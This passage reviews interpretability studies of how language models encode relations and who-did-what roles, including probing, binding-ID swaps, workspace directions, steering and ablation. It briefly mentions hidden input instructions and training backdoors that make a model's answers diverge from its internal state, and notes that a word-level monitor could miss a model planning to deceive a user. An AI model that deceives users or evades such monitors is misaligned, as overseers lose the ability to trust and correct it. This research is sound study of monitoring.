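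However, the regression could also learn such associations itself, because nouns recur across the 60 compounds. For "construction equipment", it predicted that the equipment was made of or derived from construction. Ormerod and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to "equipment", which also occurs in "steel equipment". The regression can therefore score well on nouns read separately, even if reading them together adds a great deal. The comparison within groups is better evidence about Llama, because it balances shared words.

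### Word pairs in the scanner

Brain studies of word pairs face the same difficulty. In *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) scanned people while they listened to stories. They fitted a model that predicts the brain's response to a word from the word's vector, and used it to estimate responses to thousands of new words. They represented the relation between two words as the difference between their vectors, and reported that relations correspond to overlapping patterns across large brain networks.

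Word identity could fully explain such a pattern, because the estimate for a pair contains nothing beyond the estimates for its two words. Averaging over many pairs doesn't help:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i) = \bar{y} - \bar{x}.$$

Shuffling the partners, so that a wheel is part of a tree and a branch is part of a car, doesn't change the result. The result can show how parts differ from wholes in general, but not that the brain represents which part belongs to which whole.

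In *Distributed Code for Semantic Relations Predicts Neural Similarity during Analogical Reasoning*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2021) scanned people while they judged verbal analogies. The task was to compare the relations in two word pairs, which gave participants a reason to work out each relation. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas distinguished the three types of relation in the study. A model that describes each word pair by its profile across many abstract relations predicted the similarities between activity patterns in the left superior parietal cortex.

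The words could still explain the difference between the three types if, for example, one type contained more abstract words than another. The result for individual relations is harder to attribute to single words, because the researchers compared their model with rival models. But the relation profiles are computed from the two words' vectors, so a better fit is evidence for one way of combining the words over the alternatives tested. Recombining the words, as in the groups of compounds, would separate the two explanations more directly.

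### One subject, several relations

For facts about people and places, a different partial control is to keep the subject fixed and ask about several relations. This controls for the subject but not the object. For example, Miles Davis played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. His name alone doesn't show which fact is being asked for, but the answer does, because "trumpet" is an instrument and "Alton" is a place.

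Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation can take a model from the subject to the object. If $s$ is the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, the map for relation $r$ is

$$R_r(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

Applied to the same $s$, the map for instruments should give "trumpet" and the map for birthplaces should give "Alton".

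To compute $W_r$, the researchers took eight subjects, measured how small changes in each entry of $s$ affected the model's final activation, and averaged the results. This required no training on labels. The factor $\beta$ corrects for $W_r$'s tendency to underestimate the size of the changes. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often its top prediction matched the model's own.

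Most of their results are for GPT-J, a 2021 model. They tested 47 relations, using only examples that the model answered correctly (4,652 of 9,696 for factual relations). In almost half of the relations, the map matched the model for more than 60% of subjects. It did much worse for others, such as the chief executive of a company, even though the model answered correctly, so the model must compute those relations nonlinearly.

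The maps could be relying on names, since an Italian first name, for example, suggests that someone's native language is Italian. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also applied the maps to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it. Agreement was low, and they concluded that word identity doesn't explain the result. That seems right for subjects of one token, such as "banana". The control is weaker for names of several tokens, because the embedding of "Davis" doesn't contain "Miles". Some of the improvement in later layers may therefore come from assembling the full name.

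Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested linearity in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They asked each model a question about a text, such as what tense it was in, and recorded the probabilities $p$ of the possible answers. Then they trained a linear probe to reproduce these probabilities from the activation for the text without the question. They scored the probe's probabilities $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

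$$d_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_i(y)\log\frac{p_i(y)}{q_i(y)},$$

which is zero if the two agree perfectly. For tense, it was about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Truthfulness also came out largely linear, while the results for the language of a text and for subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model.

Because the probe predicts the model's answers, it can succeed even where those answers are wrong. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but a linear probe on its middle layers approximately reproduced its wrong answers. A model that always gave the same answer would be trivial to predict, so Valer and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied.

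Their study shows that linear readout also works in models other than GPT-J, but it doesn't control for words. In "Yesterday, we watched a movie", both "yesterday" and "watched" reveal the tense. In addition, the four properties belong to whole sentences, so the results don't show how well linear maps capture facts about people or places in these models.

### Pairs that stand in more than one relation

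In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) examined why probes identify some factual relations better than others. They used 16 relations from FewRel, a dataset of sentences with labelled entities, and four models from the Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models each sentence with blanks in place of the entities and had them complete it. The researchers read the activations just before the model produced the second entity, so the probe couldn't rely on that name appearing in the text.

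Their best probes used the separate contributions of the attention heads. With five relations and five training examples for each, accuracy reached 91.1%. With all 16 relations, the results varied widely. The table shows F1, which combines the share of the probe's predictions for a relation that are correct with the share of that relation's cases it finds. The connection count is the average number of direct links between two such entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

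| Relation | Distinct objects in Wikidata | Mean connections | F1 in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99.2% |
| voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 90.7% |
| crosses | 15,572 | 1.09 | 89.6% |
| follows | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 69.8% |
| child | 1,216,423 | 2.00 | 47.6% |
| spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.7% |
| part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 39.8% |

Probes did better on relations with few possible objects and few other links between the entities. Popovič and Färber suggest that if two entities are related in several ways, the model may encode these relations in overlapping directions, which would make them harder to separate. They note that their correlations can't distinguish this from other explanations.

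Entity types are a simpler explanation. Only stars, galaxies and similar objects have a constellation, so a probe can identify that relation by detecting that the subject is astronomical. "Mother", "child" and "spouse" all connect people, so entity type can't separate them. The probe found 46% of these cases on average. It would have found 33% by detecting that a sentence was about family and guessing among the three relations. The extra 13 points could come from the relation itself or from words such as "wife" and "son".

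The connection count is also a doubtful measure of how many ways two entities are related. Wikidata often records a relation in both directions, listing the child under the parent and the parent under the child. An average count close to 2 for "child" probably reflects this double recording more than any additional relation between the two people.

Popovič and Färber don't describe a split by entity, so the same names could occur in training and test. For "constellation" some repetition is unavoidable, because the dataset has 700 examples and there are only 88 constellations. But with five training examples, the correct constellation would appear among them only about 6% of the time if all constellations were equally common, so repeated objects can't account for an F1 of 99%. Shared astronomical vocabulary is a much more likely shortcut, and a split by entity wouldn't remove it.

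They looked for such shortcuts by tracing the probe's decisions back to individual tokens. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of errors closely followed words typical of the predicted relation, and they concluded that word cues weren't the main influence. But a shortcut that works produces correct answers, so counting errors misses most of its effect. Nearly half the evidence for the probe's predictions came from tokens typical of the predicted relation.

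A stricter test would use pairs for which two relations are true. For example, Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg and died there, and Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France. Every ordered pair could then occur equally often with both labels in true sentences, so a probe could not predict the relation from the names or the types of entity. It could still use words such as "born" and "capital", so the researcher would have to train on some wordings and test on others, as with "in" and "on".

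## Does the model use the relation that a probe finds?

Even on a perfectly balanced set, a probe's success shows only that an activation contains information about a relation. Later layers may ignore that information. Suppose the activation $h$ at the end of "The doctor helped the lawyer" moves one way along a line when the doctor is the agent and the other way when the lawyer is. A probe with weights $w$ along that line scores 100%. Suppose also that the rest of the model computes its preference for the answer "doctor" as $v \cdot h$. If $v$ and $w$ are at right angles, then

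$$v\cdot(h + c\,w) = v\cdot h \quad \text{for every } c,$$

so reversing the role information would not affect the answer. The model would have to find the agent some other way, for example by attending to the nouns directly.

To test whether a model uses the relation that a probe finds, researchers have to change the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Denning and colleagues found role information in BERT's attention weights but left it to future work to test whether that information affects the model's predictions.

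### Patching, steering and ablation

There are three common ways to change an activation. Patching replaces it with an activation from another text, steering adds a vector to it, and ablation removes part of it.

| Intervention | Change to the activation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h \leftarrow h'$ | A source sentence with the same roles |
| Steering | $h \leftarrow h + c\,r$ | A random direction of the same length |
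| Ablation | $h \leftarrow h - VV^\top h$ | Random directions, equal in number |

The columns of $V$ are the directions to remove, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The comparisons matter because almost any large change disturbs a model somewhat.

Patching is much easier to interpret when the two sentences contain the same words. Suppose a model reads "The doctor helped the lawyer" and then has to say who helped. A researcher replaces the activation at the full stop with the one from "The lawyer helped the doctor", and the answer changes to "lawyer". Both sentences have the same words, so the patch can't have introduced a new one. If the replacement activation had come from "The chef helped the student", the model might have answered "chef" just because the patch contained that word.

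The two sentences still differ in noun order, so the researcher can also patch from the passive "The lawyer was helped by the doctor". This patch should leave the answer unchanged if the activation encodes who helped whom, and change it if the activation encodes only which noun came first.

The result also depends on where the researcher patches. In the last layer, the activation at the final token determines the next word, so replacing it always replaces the answer, and the researcher learns nothing about how the model computed it. Patching the full stop in an earlier layer may leave the answer unchanged, because the model can still attend to the unpatched nouns. An unchanged answer would show that the model doesn't depend on this activation, but the model could still use role information stored elsewhere.

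### Exchanging who lives where

The best-known swap of this kind comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lives in. The model has to keep track of which country goes with which person, because the pairing exists only in the text and can't have been memorised.

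They proposed that the model marks the members of each pair with matching vectors, which they called binding IDs. The activation at the $k$-th person $e$ or country $a$ would then be a sum of two parts:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The first part identifies the word, and the second identifies the pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose second part matches his.

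The experiment tested this in LLaMA with 30 billion parameters:

1. They ran the model on 500 samples with varying names and countries.
2. They subtracted the average activation of the first country from that of the second. Since any country could appear in either place, the parts that identify the words cancelled, leaving an estimate of $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$.
3. In a new text, they added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. The words stayed where they were, but their marks changed places.
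4. They asked about each person and scored the answers against the original text.

They made the same exchange for the people's names, and then for both at once.

| Marks exchanged between | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Either or both, using random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

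A score near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edit had only destroyed the pairing, the model would have guessed and scored about 50%. Exchanging both sets of marks restored the original pairing, so damage to the activations can't explain the errors. The model's answers followed the edited pairing, which is much stronger evidence that it uses the pairing than a probe could give.

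The marks also worked across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the marks and inserted marks estimated from the same task or a different one. Accuracy was about 30% without marks, 88% with marks from the same task, and 71% with marks from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was only 47% with marks from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. The method worked better in larger models, but in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

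The content of the marks is less certain. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position that the model assigned to each word and found little effect on the answers. But they did this after the model had processed the text, so the marks could already have recorded which pair came first.

### Reading out whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the same marks to decode statements such as "Carol lives in Italy". Training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical, so they combined four probes for single words, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. At each token, each probe outputs either a word from its list or "none". The method then assigns every country, occupation and food to the name with the most similar mark.

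To measure this similarity, they had to find the part of the activation that contains the marks. They first moved the marks of two pairs to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess which country went with which name. Then they shifted the names' activations along a vector $x$ and the countries' along a vector $y$, in opposite directions for the two pairs. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the correct country. Without a shift it is 0.5, and it rises when $x$ and $y$ act as matching marks. For small shifts,

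$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + x^\top H y, \qquad H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F,$$

and the matrix $H$ shows which directions the model treats as matching. This differs from training a probe on labelled pairs, because $H$ comes from the effect of the activations on the model's answers.

Each text described two people. The researchers trained the word probes on simple templates and tested the complete method on short stories and their Spanish translations. They scored it with the Jaccard index, the number of statements in both the decoded and the correct set divided by the number in either. The method's score was within 10% of the score from prompting the model, Tulu-2-13b, directly.

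They also tried three situations in which the model's answers often contradicted the text: instructions hidden in the input, a backdoor added in training, and gender bias. In all three, the decoded statements were more accurate than the answers. So pairings could be decoded from a real model's activations even though the model didn't follow them when it answered.

However, the method can't decode relations in general. It derives "lives in" from the fact that Italy is a country, so it couldn't distinguish living in Italy from having left it. Its similarity measure is symmetric, so it could show that the doctor and the lawyer belong together, but not which one helped the other. Feng and colleagues list roles and changes of state as subjects for further work.

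### Longer lists and several mechanisms

The early experiments on binding used lists of two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 pairs and found that models don't rely on a single kind of mark. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Their patching experiments used texts with the same words in different pairings. In one example, the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, at a layer before the model retrieves the answer, and used the model's new answer to determine what the activation carried.

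| Information in the copied activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair on the list | jam |
| The person is Ann | ale |
| The food is pie | pie |

For pairs at the beginning and end of the list, position almost completely determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many errors fell on neighbouring pairs. The model compensated by using the other two kinds of information. A formula combining all three predicted the next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

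Copying "pie" might only transfer a finished answer, as in the last layer. This experiment alone can't rule that out, so the researchers ran a further test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirm that models use information about pairings from the text, but they revise the account of what form that information takes. An experiment with only two pairs can't show whether a model could use anything besides their order, because "first" and "second" are enough to tell them apart.

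Models may also store this information somewhere other than where researchers look. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used 100 probes, one for each object, on texts in which objects move between boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the last token's activation did not encode the contents of all the boxes. A model doesn't need such a summary if it looks up a box's contents when asked about that box. High scores also need careful interpretation here, because most objects are outside any given box. If seven boxes hold three objects each, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%.

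### Directions for words the model could say

The most direct test of roles comes from research on which of its internal concepts a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for an activation direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to say "soccer", immediately or later in the text.

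To find these directions, they measured how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same and later tokens, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ gives a direction for one token, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to output a word from the word's use in one particular text.

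A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so all these directions together could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore allowed only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The best approximation of an activation under this restriction is its workspace component, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its contents widely available for speech and reasoning.

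In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it named soccer. After they swapped the components for soccer and rugby, it named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split a broader vector for each concept into its workspace component and the rest. At equal strength, swapping the workspace components worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the rest worked in 5%. They had chosen the workspace directions for their effect on speech, so some effect was expected, but the small effect of swapping the rest was not guaranteed.

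The workspace yields a list of words, and a list doesn't show how its words are related. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also contains roles.

### Four sentences about one participant

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. "B" stands for billion parameters, and "IT" marks the only one of the three models that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

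The dataset combines three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) with four types of construction (active–passive, cleft, relative clause, and dative, as in "gave the nurse a book"). Each combination has 50 families of sentences, for a total of 600 families. Each family has one target person and four sentences, which present the target as agent and as patient, in first and in second place. This gives 2,400 sentences in total.

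They illustrate the method with a doctor and a lawyer. After each sentence, the model reads the question "Who treated someone?" and the beginning of an answer, "The". The table gives the next-word probabilities and $\ell = \log(P(\text{doctor})/P(\text{lawyer}))$, which is positive when "doctor" is more probable than "lawyer".

| Sentence | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 0.99376 | 0.00016 | +8.75 |
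| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 0.99543 | 0.00023 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 0.26712 | 0.72611 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 0.08452 | 0.90863 | −2.38 |

The model ranks the correct answer higher every time, but by a much wider margin when that answer is "doctor". A simple explanation is that doctors usually do the treating. Dawlah and colleagues instead suggest that the model is more confident in naming the agent than in not naming the patient, but the correct answer is the agent in all four sentences. Typical roles may also be a problem in the main set, because for many verbs a teacher and a student are not equally likely to be the agent. A probe could then identify the target's role partly by detecting which sentences are unusual.

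### Near-perfect decoding, but not from the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the target was the agent or the patient from activations about three-quarters of the way through each model. They compared the full residual stream with three parts of it: a workspace component made from 16 word directions, everything outside that component, and a random 16-dimensional subspace. These are the scores at the last token for sentences about the same pairs of people.

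| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Residual stream without the workspace component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

A linear probe can get at most 75% on active–passive families from separate signals for noun order and voice, so those signals can't explain the scores in the first row. The activations must encode some combination of the two, or the plausibility of the sentence. It is less clear how new the test sentences were, because these scores come from a test within pairs of people, and the paper doesn't explain how it split the data for that test. The methods section describes holding out whole pairs.

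Decoding and behaviour also differed in Qwen. The probe identified the target's role in 98.9% of sentences, but the model answered only 79.0% of the role questions correctly. Gemma-3-12B answered 88.3% correctly and Gemma-3-27B-IT answered 99.0%.

The workspace component did slightly worse than the random subspace in all three models. If anything, the comparison favors the workspace, because the method chooses 16 new word directions for every activation, while the random directions stay the same. Neither stronger probes that could multiply numbers in the activation nor other penalties on large weights reversed this order. With the best penalty, the workspace reached 64.5% and the random subspace reached 67.8% to 72.4%.

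The workspace scores are somewhat above chance, although Dawlah and colleagues describe them as at chance. Even if each of the 600 families counts as only one observation, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so 57.3% is well above 50%. The workspace may contain a little role information or some of the plausibility signal. The words in it were often grammatical terms, such as "noun" and "Passive", which describe the sentence but don't show who did what.

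### Transfer to a new pair of people

Dawlah and colleagues held out one pair from training. For example, they trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students and tested on drivers and passengers. The scores at the last token fell far below chance. The next table also shows the scores at the target's own token.

| Source | Last token | Target's token |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 28.3% | 59.4–64.4% |
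| Residual stream without the workspace component | 28.1% | 60.3–62.6% |
| Workspace component | 32.0% | 51.0–52.4% |

The scores at the last token were the same in all three models, which suggests that they come from the labels or the split rather than from anything the models have in common. A label whose meaning changes from pair to pair can produce such scores, as can a slight imbalance in the training data. Plausibility could also produce them if the target is the likelier agent in the training pairs and the less likely one in the test pair. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup but don't identify the cause, so these scores provide little evidence about whether the models have a general code for roles.

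At the target's token, the probe has the same task for every pair, which is to decide whether that person is the agent. But these models read from left to right, so the probe can only guess when the target comes first. If this holds in all four constructions, the highest possible score is 75%. The overall score of 64.4% then corresponds to about 79% on sentences where the target comes second, so the probe transfers better than the overall score suggests.

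The random subspace reached 57.5% to 71.3% at the target's token. Its best score, in Qwen, was well above the 59.4% for the full residual stream, although a projection can't contain more information than the activation it comes from. The probe on the full stream probably fitted details of its two training pairs that didn't carry over to the third. The ranking of sources could easily change with more than three pairs of people.

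### Steering an answer without changing the roles

Dawlah and colleagues next looked for a direction that makes the model treat the target as the agent. They used the gradient of the model's preference for the target's name, averaged over a separate set of sentences:

$$r = \text{unit}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_h\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{other}})\right),$$

where $z$ is the model's score for a name before it computes probabilities. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing the activation along $r$ raised the log-odds of answering with the target's name by 0.94, and pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99. A random direction of the same length changed them by 0.01.

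Such a direction may promote the word "doctor" without making the doctor the agent. If it adds 0.94 to $\ell$ in every sentence, the model becomes more likely to answer "doctor" whether or not the doctor treated anyone. Dawlah and colleagues therefore measured how the push changed the gap in $\ell$ between sentences where the target is the agent and sentences where it is the patient. In the worked family, $\ell$ averaged over noun order is 8.56 for the agent and −1.69 for the patient, a gap of 10.25. They expected the gap to shrink if the push changed the target's role, because the push would have more effect in the sentence where the target doesn't already have the role that the direction points to.

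They compared the push with a push along the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B-IT, where a positive number means the gap shrank.

| Strength | Change in log-odds | Gap score, target's direction | Gap score, absent person's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.0134 | −0.0161 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.0568 | −0.0561 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.1809 | −0.2161 |

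The gap grew slightly, and it grew about as much for the absent person. In the other two models, the push also affected the gap no more than the controls did, and in Qwen it didn't even steer the answers. This result calls for caution about steering experiments in general. When Tehenan and colleagues added a direction for a spatial relation, the model's answer changed to match, but the direction may have worked partly by making the relation word more likely.

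The workspace may still play a part in assigning roles, for two reasons. A push that made the target more agent-like by the same amount in both sentences would leave the gap score unchanged, so the score can miss a real effect. The edits may also have been too weak. To check their strength, Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the word components for "doctor" and "nurse", as Gurnee and colleagues had done with sports. The exchange should have shifted the probability of the other name by at least 0.05, but the shifts were 0.0012 in Qwen, 0.0048 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 in Gemma-3-27B-IT.

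Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that this failure limits what the steering results can show. One possible reason for the failure is that they edited a single layer at one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the components for sports at every token. Dawlah and colleagues suggest patching in the activation from the sentence with opposite roles as a better check, which would show how far the answers can move when the edit contains everything that differs between the two sentences.

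### Removing the workspace

The ablation experiment removed the ten most active word directions from one layer. A drop in correct answers about roles could simply mean that the model had lost track of the people, so Dawlah and colleagues also asked which person matched a description of a profession. They measured the damage to roles as

$$\Delta = \text{share of the role margin lost} - \text{share of the recall margin lost},$$

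where the margin is the log-odds in favour of the correct answer. They compared this with removing ten random directions.

| Model | Edited token | Role accuracy, before and after | $\Delta$, workspace | $\Delta$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | target | 79.0% → 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | last | 79.0% → 79.2% | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | target | 88.3% → 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
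| Gemma-3-12B | last | 88.3% → 88.3% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | target | 99.0% → 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | last | 99.0% → 99.1% | −0.001 | 0.000 |

They count one positive result, Gemma-3-27B-IT at the target's token. The effect's 95% confidence interval is 0.262 to 0.288, and the effect recurred with two other sets of word directions, including one from a modified method called R-lens. Random directions did almost no damage, so the ten word directions matter for answering the role question in that model. But they may matter because they help identify the person rather than because they contain the role. The recall question only partly controls for this, because matching a description of a profession may be easier than retrieving a name.

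Gemma-3-12B has almost the same $\Delta$ at the target's token. Dawlah and colleagues exclude it because the two kinds of question were not equally difficult and random directions also did some damage. But they define difficulty by accuracy before any edit, so it shouldn't depend on which token they edit. Gemma also passes the difficulty check at the last token. The true count could therefore be two models out of three.

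They say they can't separate the effect of instruction training from that of model size. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen also has 27 billion parameters and showed no damage, even though the edit changed its activations about five times as much as the random edit did.

If the workspace has little information about roles, a monitor that reads only the workspace's words would give similar results whether the model plans to deceive a user or suspects the user of planning to deceive it.

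### Why the scores differ from earlier ones

Dawlah and colleagues' probes reached nearly 99% at the last token, where most of Denning and colleagues' classifiers stayed below 60%. Language models had improved between the two studies, but almost everything else differed too, so that improvement may not explain the gap.

| | Denning and colleagues | Dawlah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do two sentences have the same roles? | Is the target the agent or the patient? |
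| New in the test | Two of 12 constructions | Sentences about the same pairs of people |
| Models | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2, Persimmon | Qwen3.6 and two Gemma 3 models |
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| Constructions | 12 ways to describe giving | Four types, with several verbs |

The difficulty of the task alone could account for much of the gap. Comparing two sentences is hard for a linear classifier even when both activations encode the roles clearly, and Denning and colleagues' classifiers also had to work on constructions absent from their training data. Their best layer's score still fell from 65.8% for sentences that differed in one grammatical feature to 54.2% for those that differed in three.

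Dawlah and colleagues found that, with the same models, token and kind of probe, accuracy fell from about 98% to 28% when the test used a new pair of people. Neither study trained a probe on some constructions and tested it on others in a recent model, so it remains unclear whether newer models represent roles more consistently or faced an easier test.
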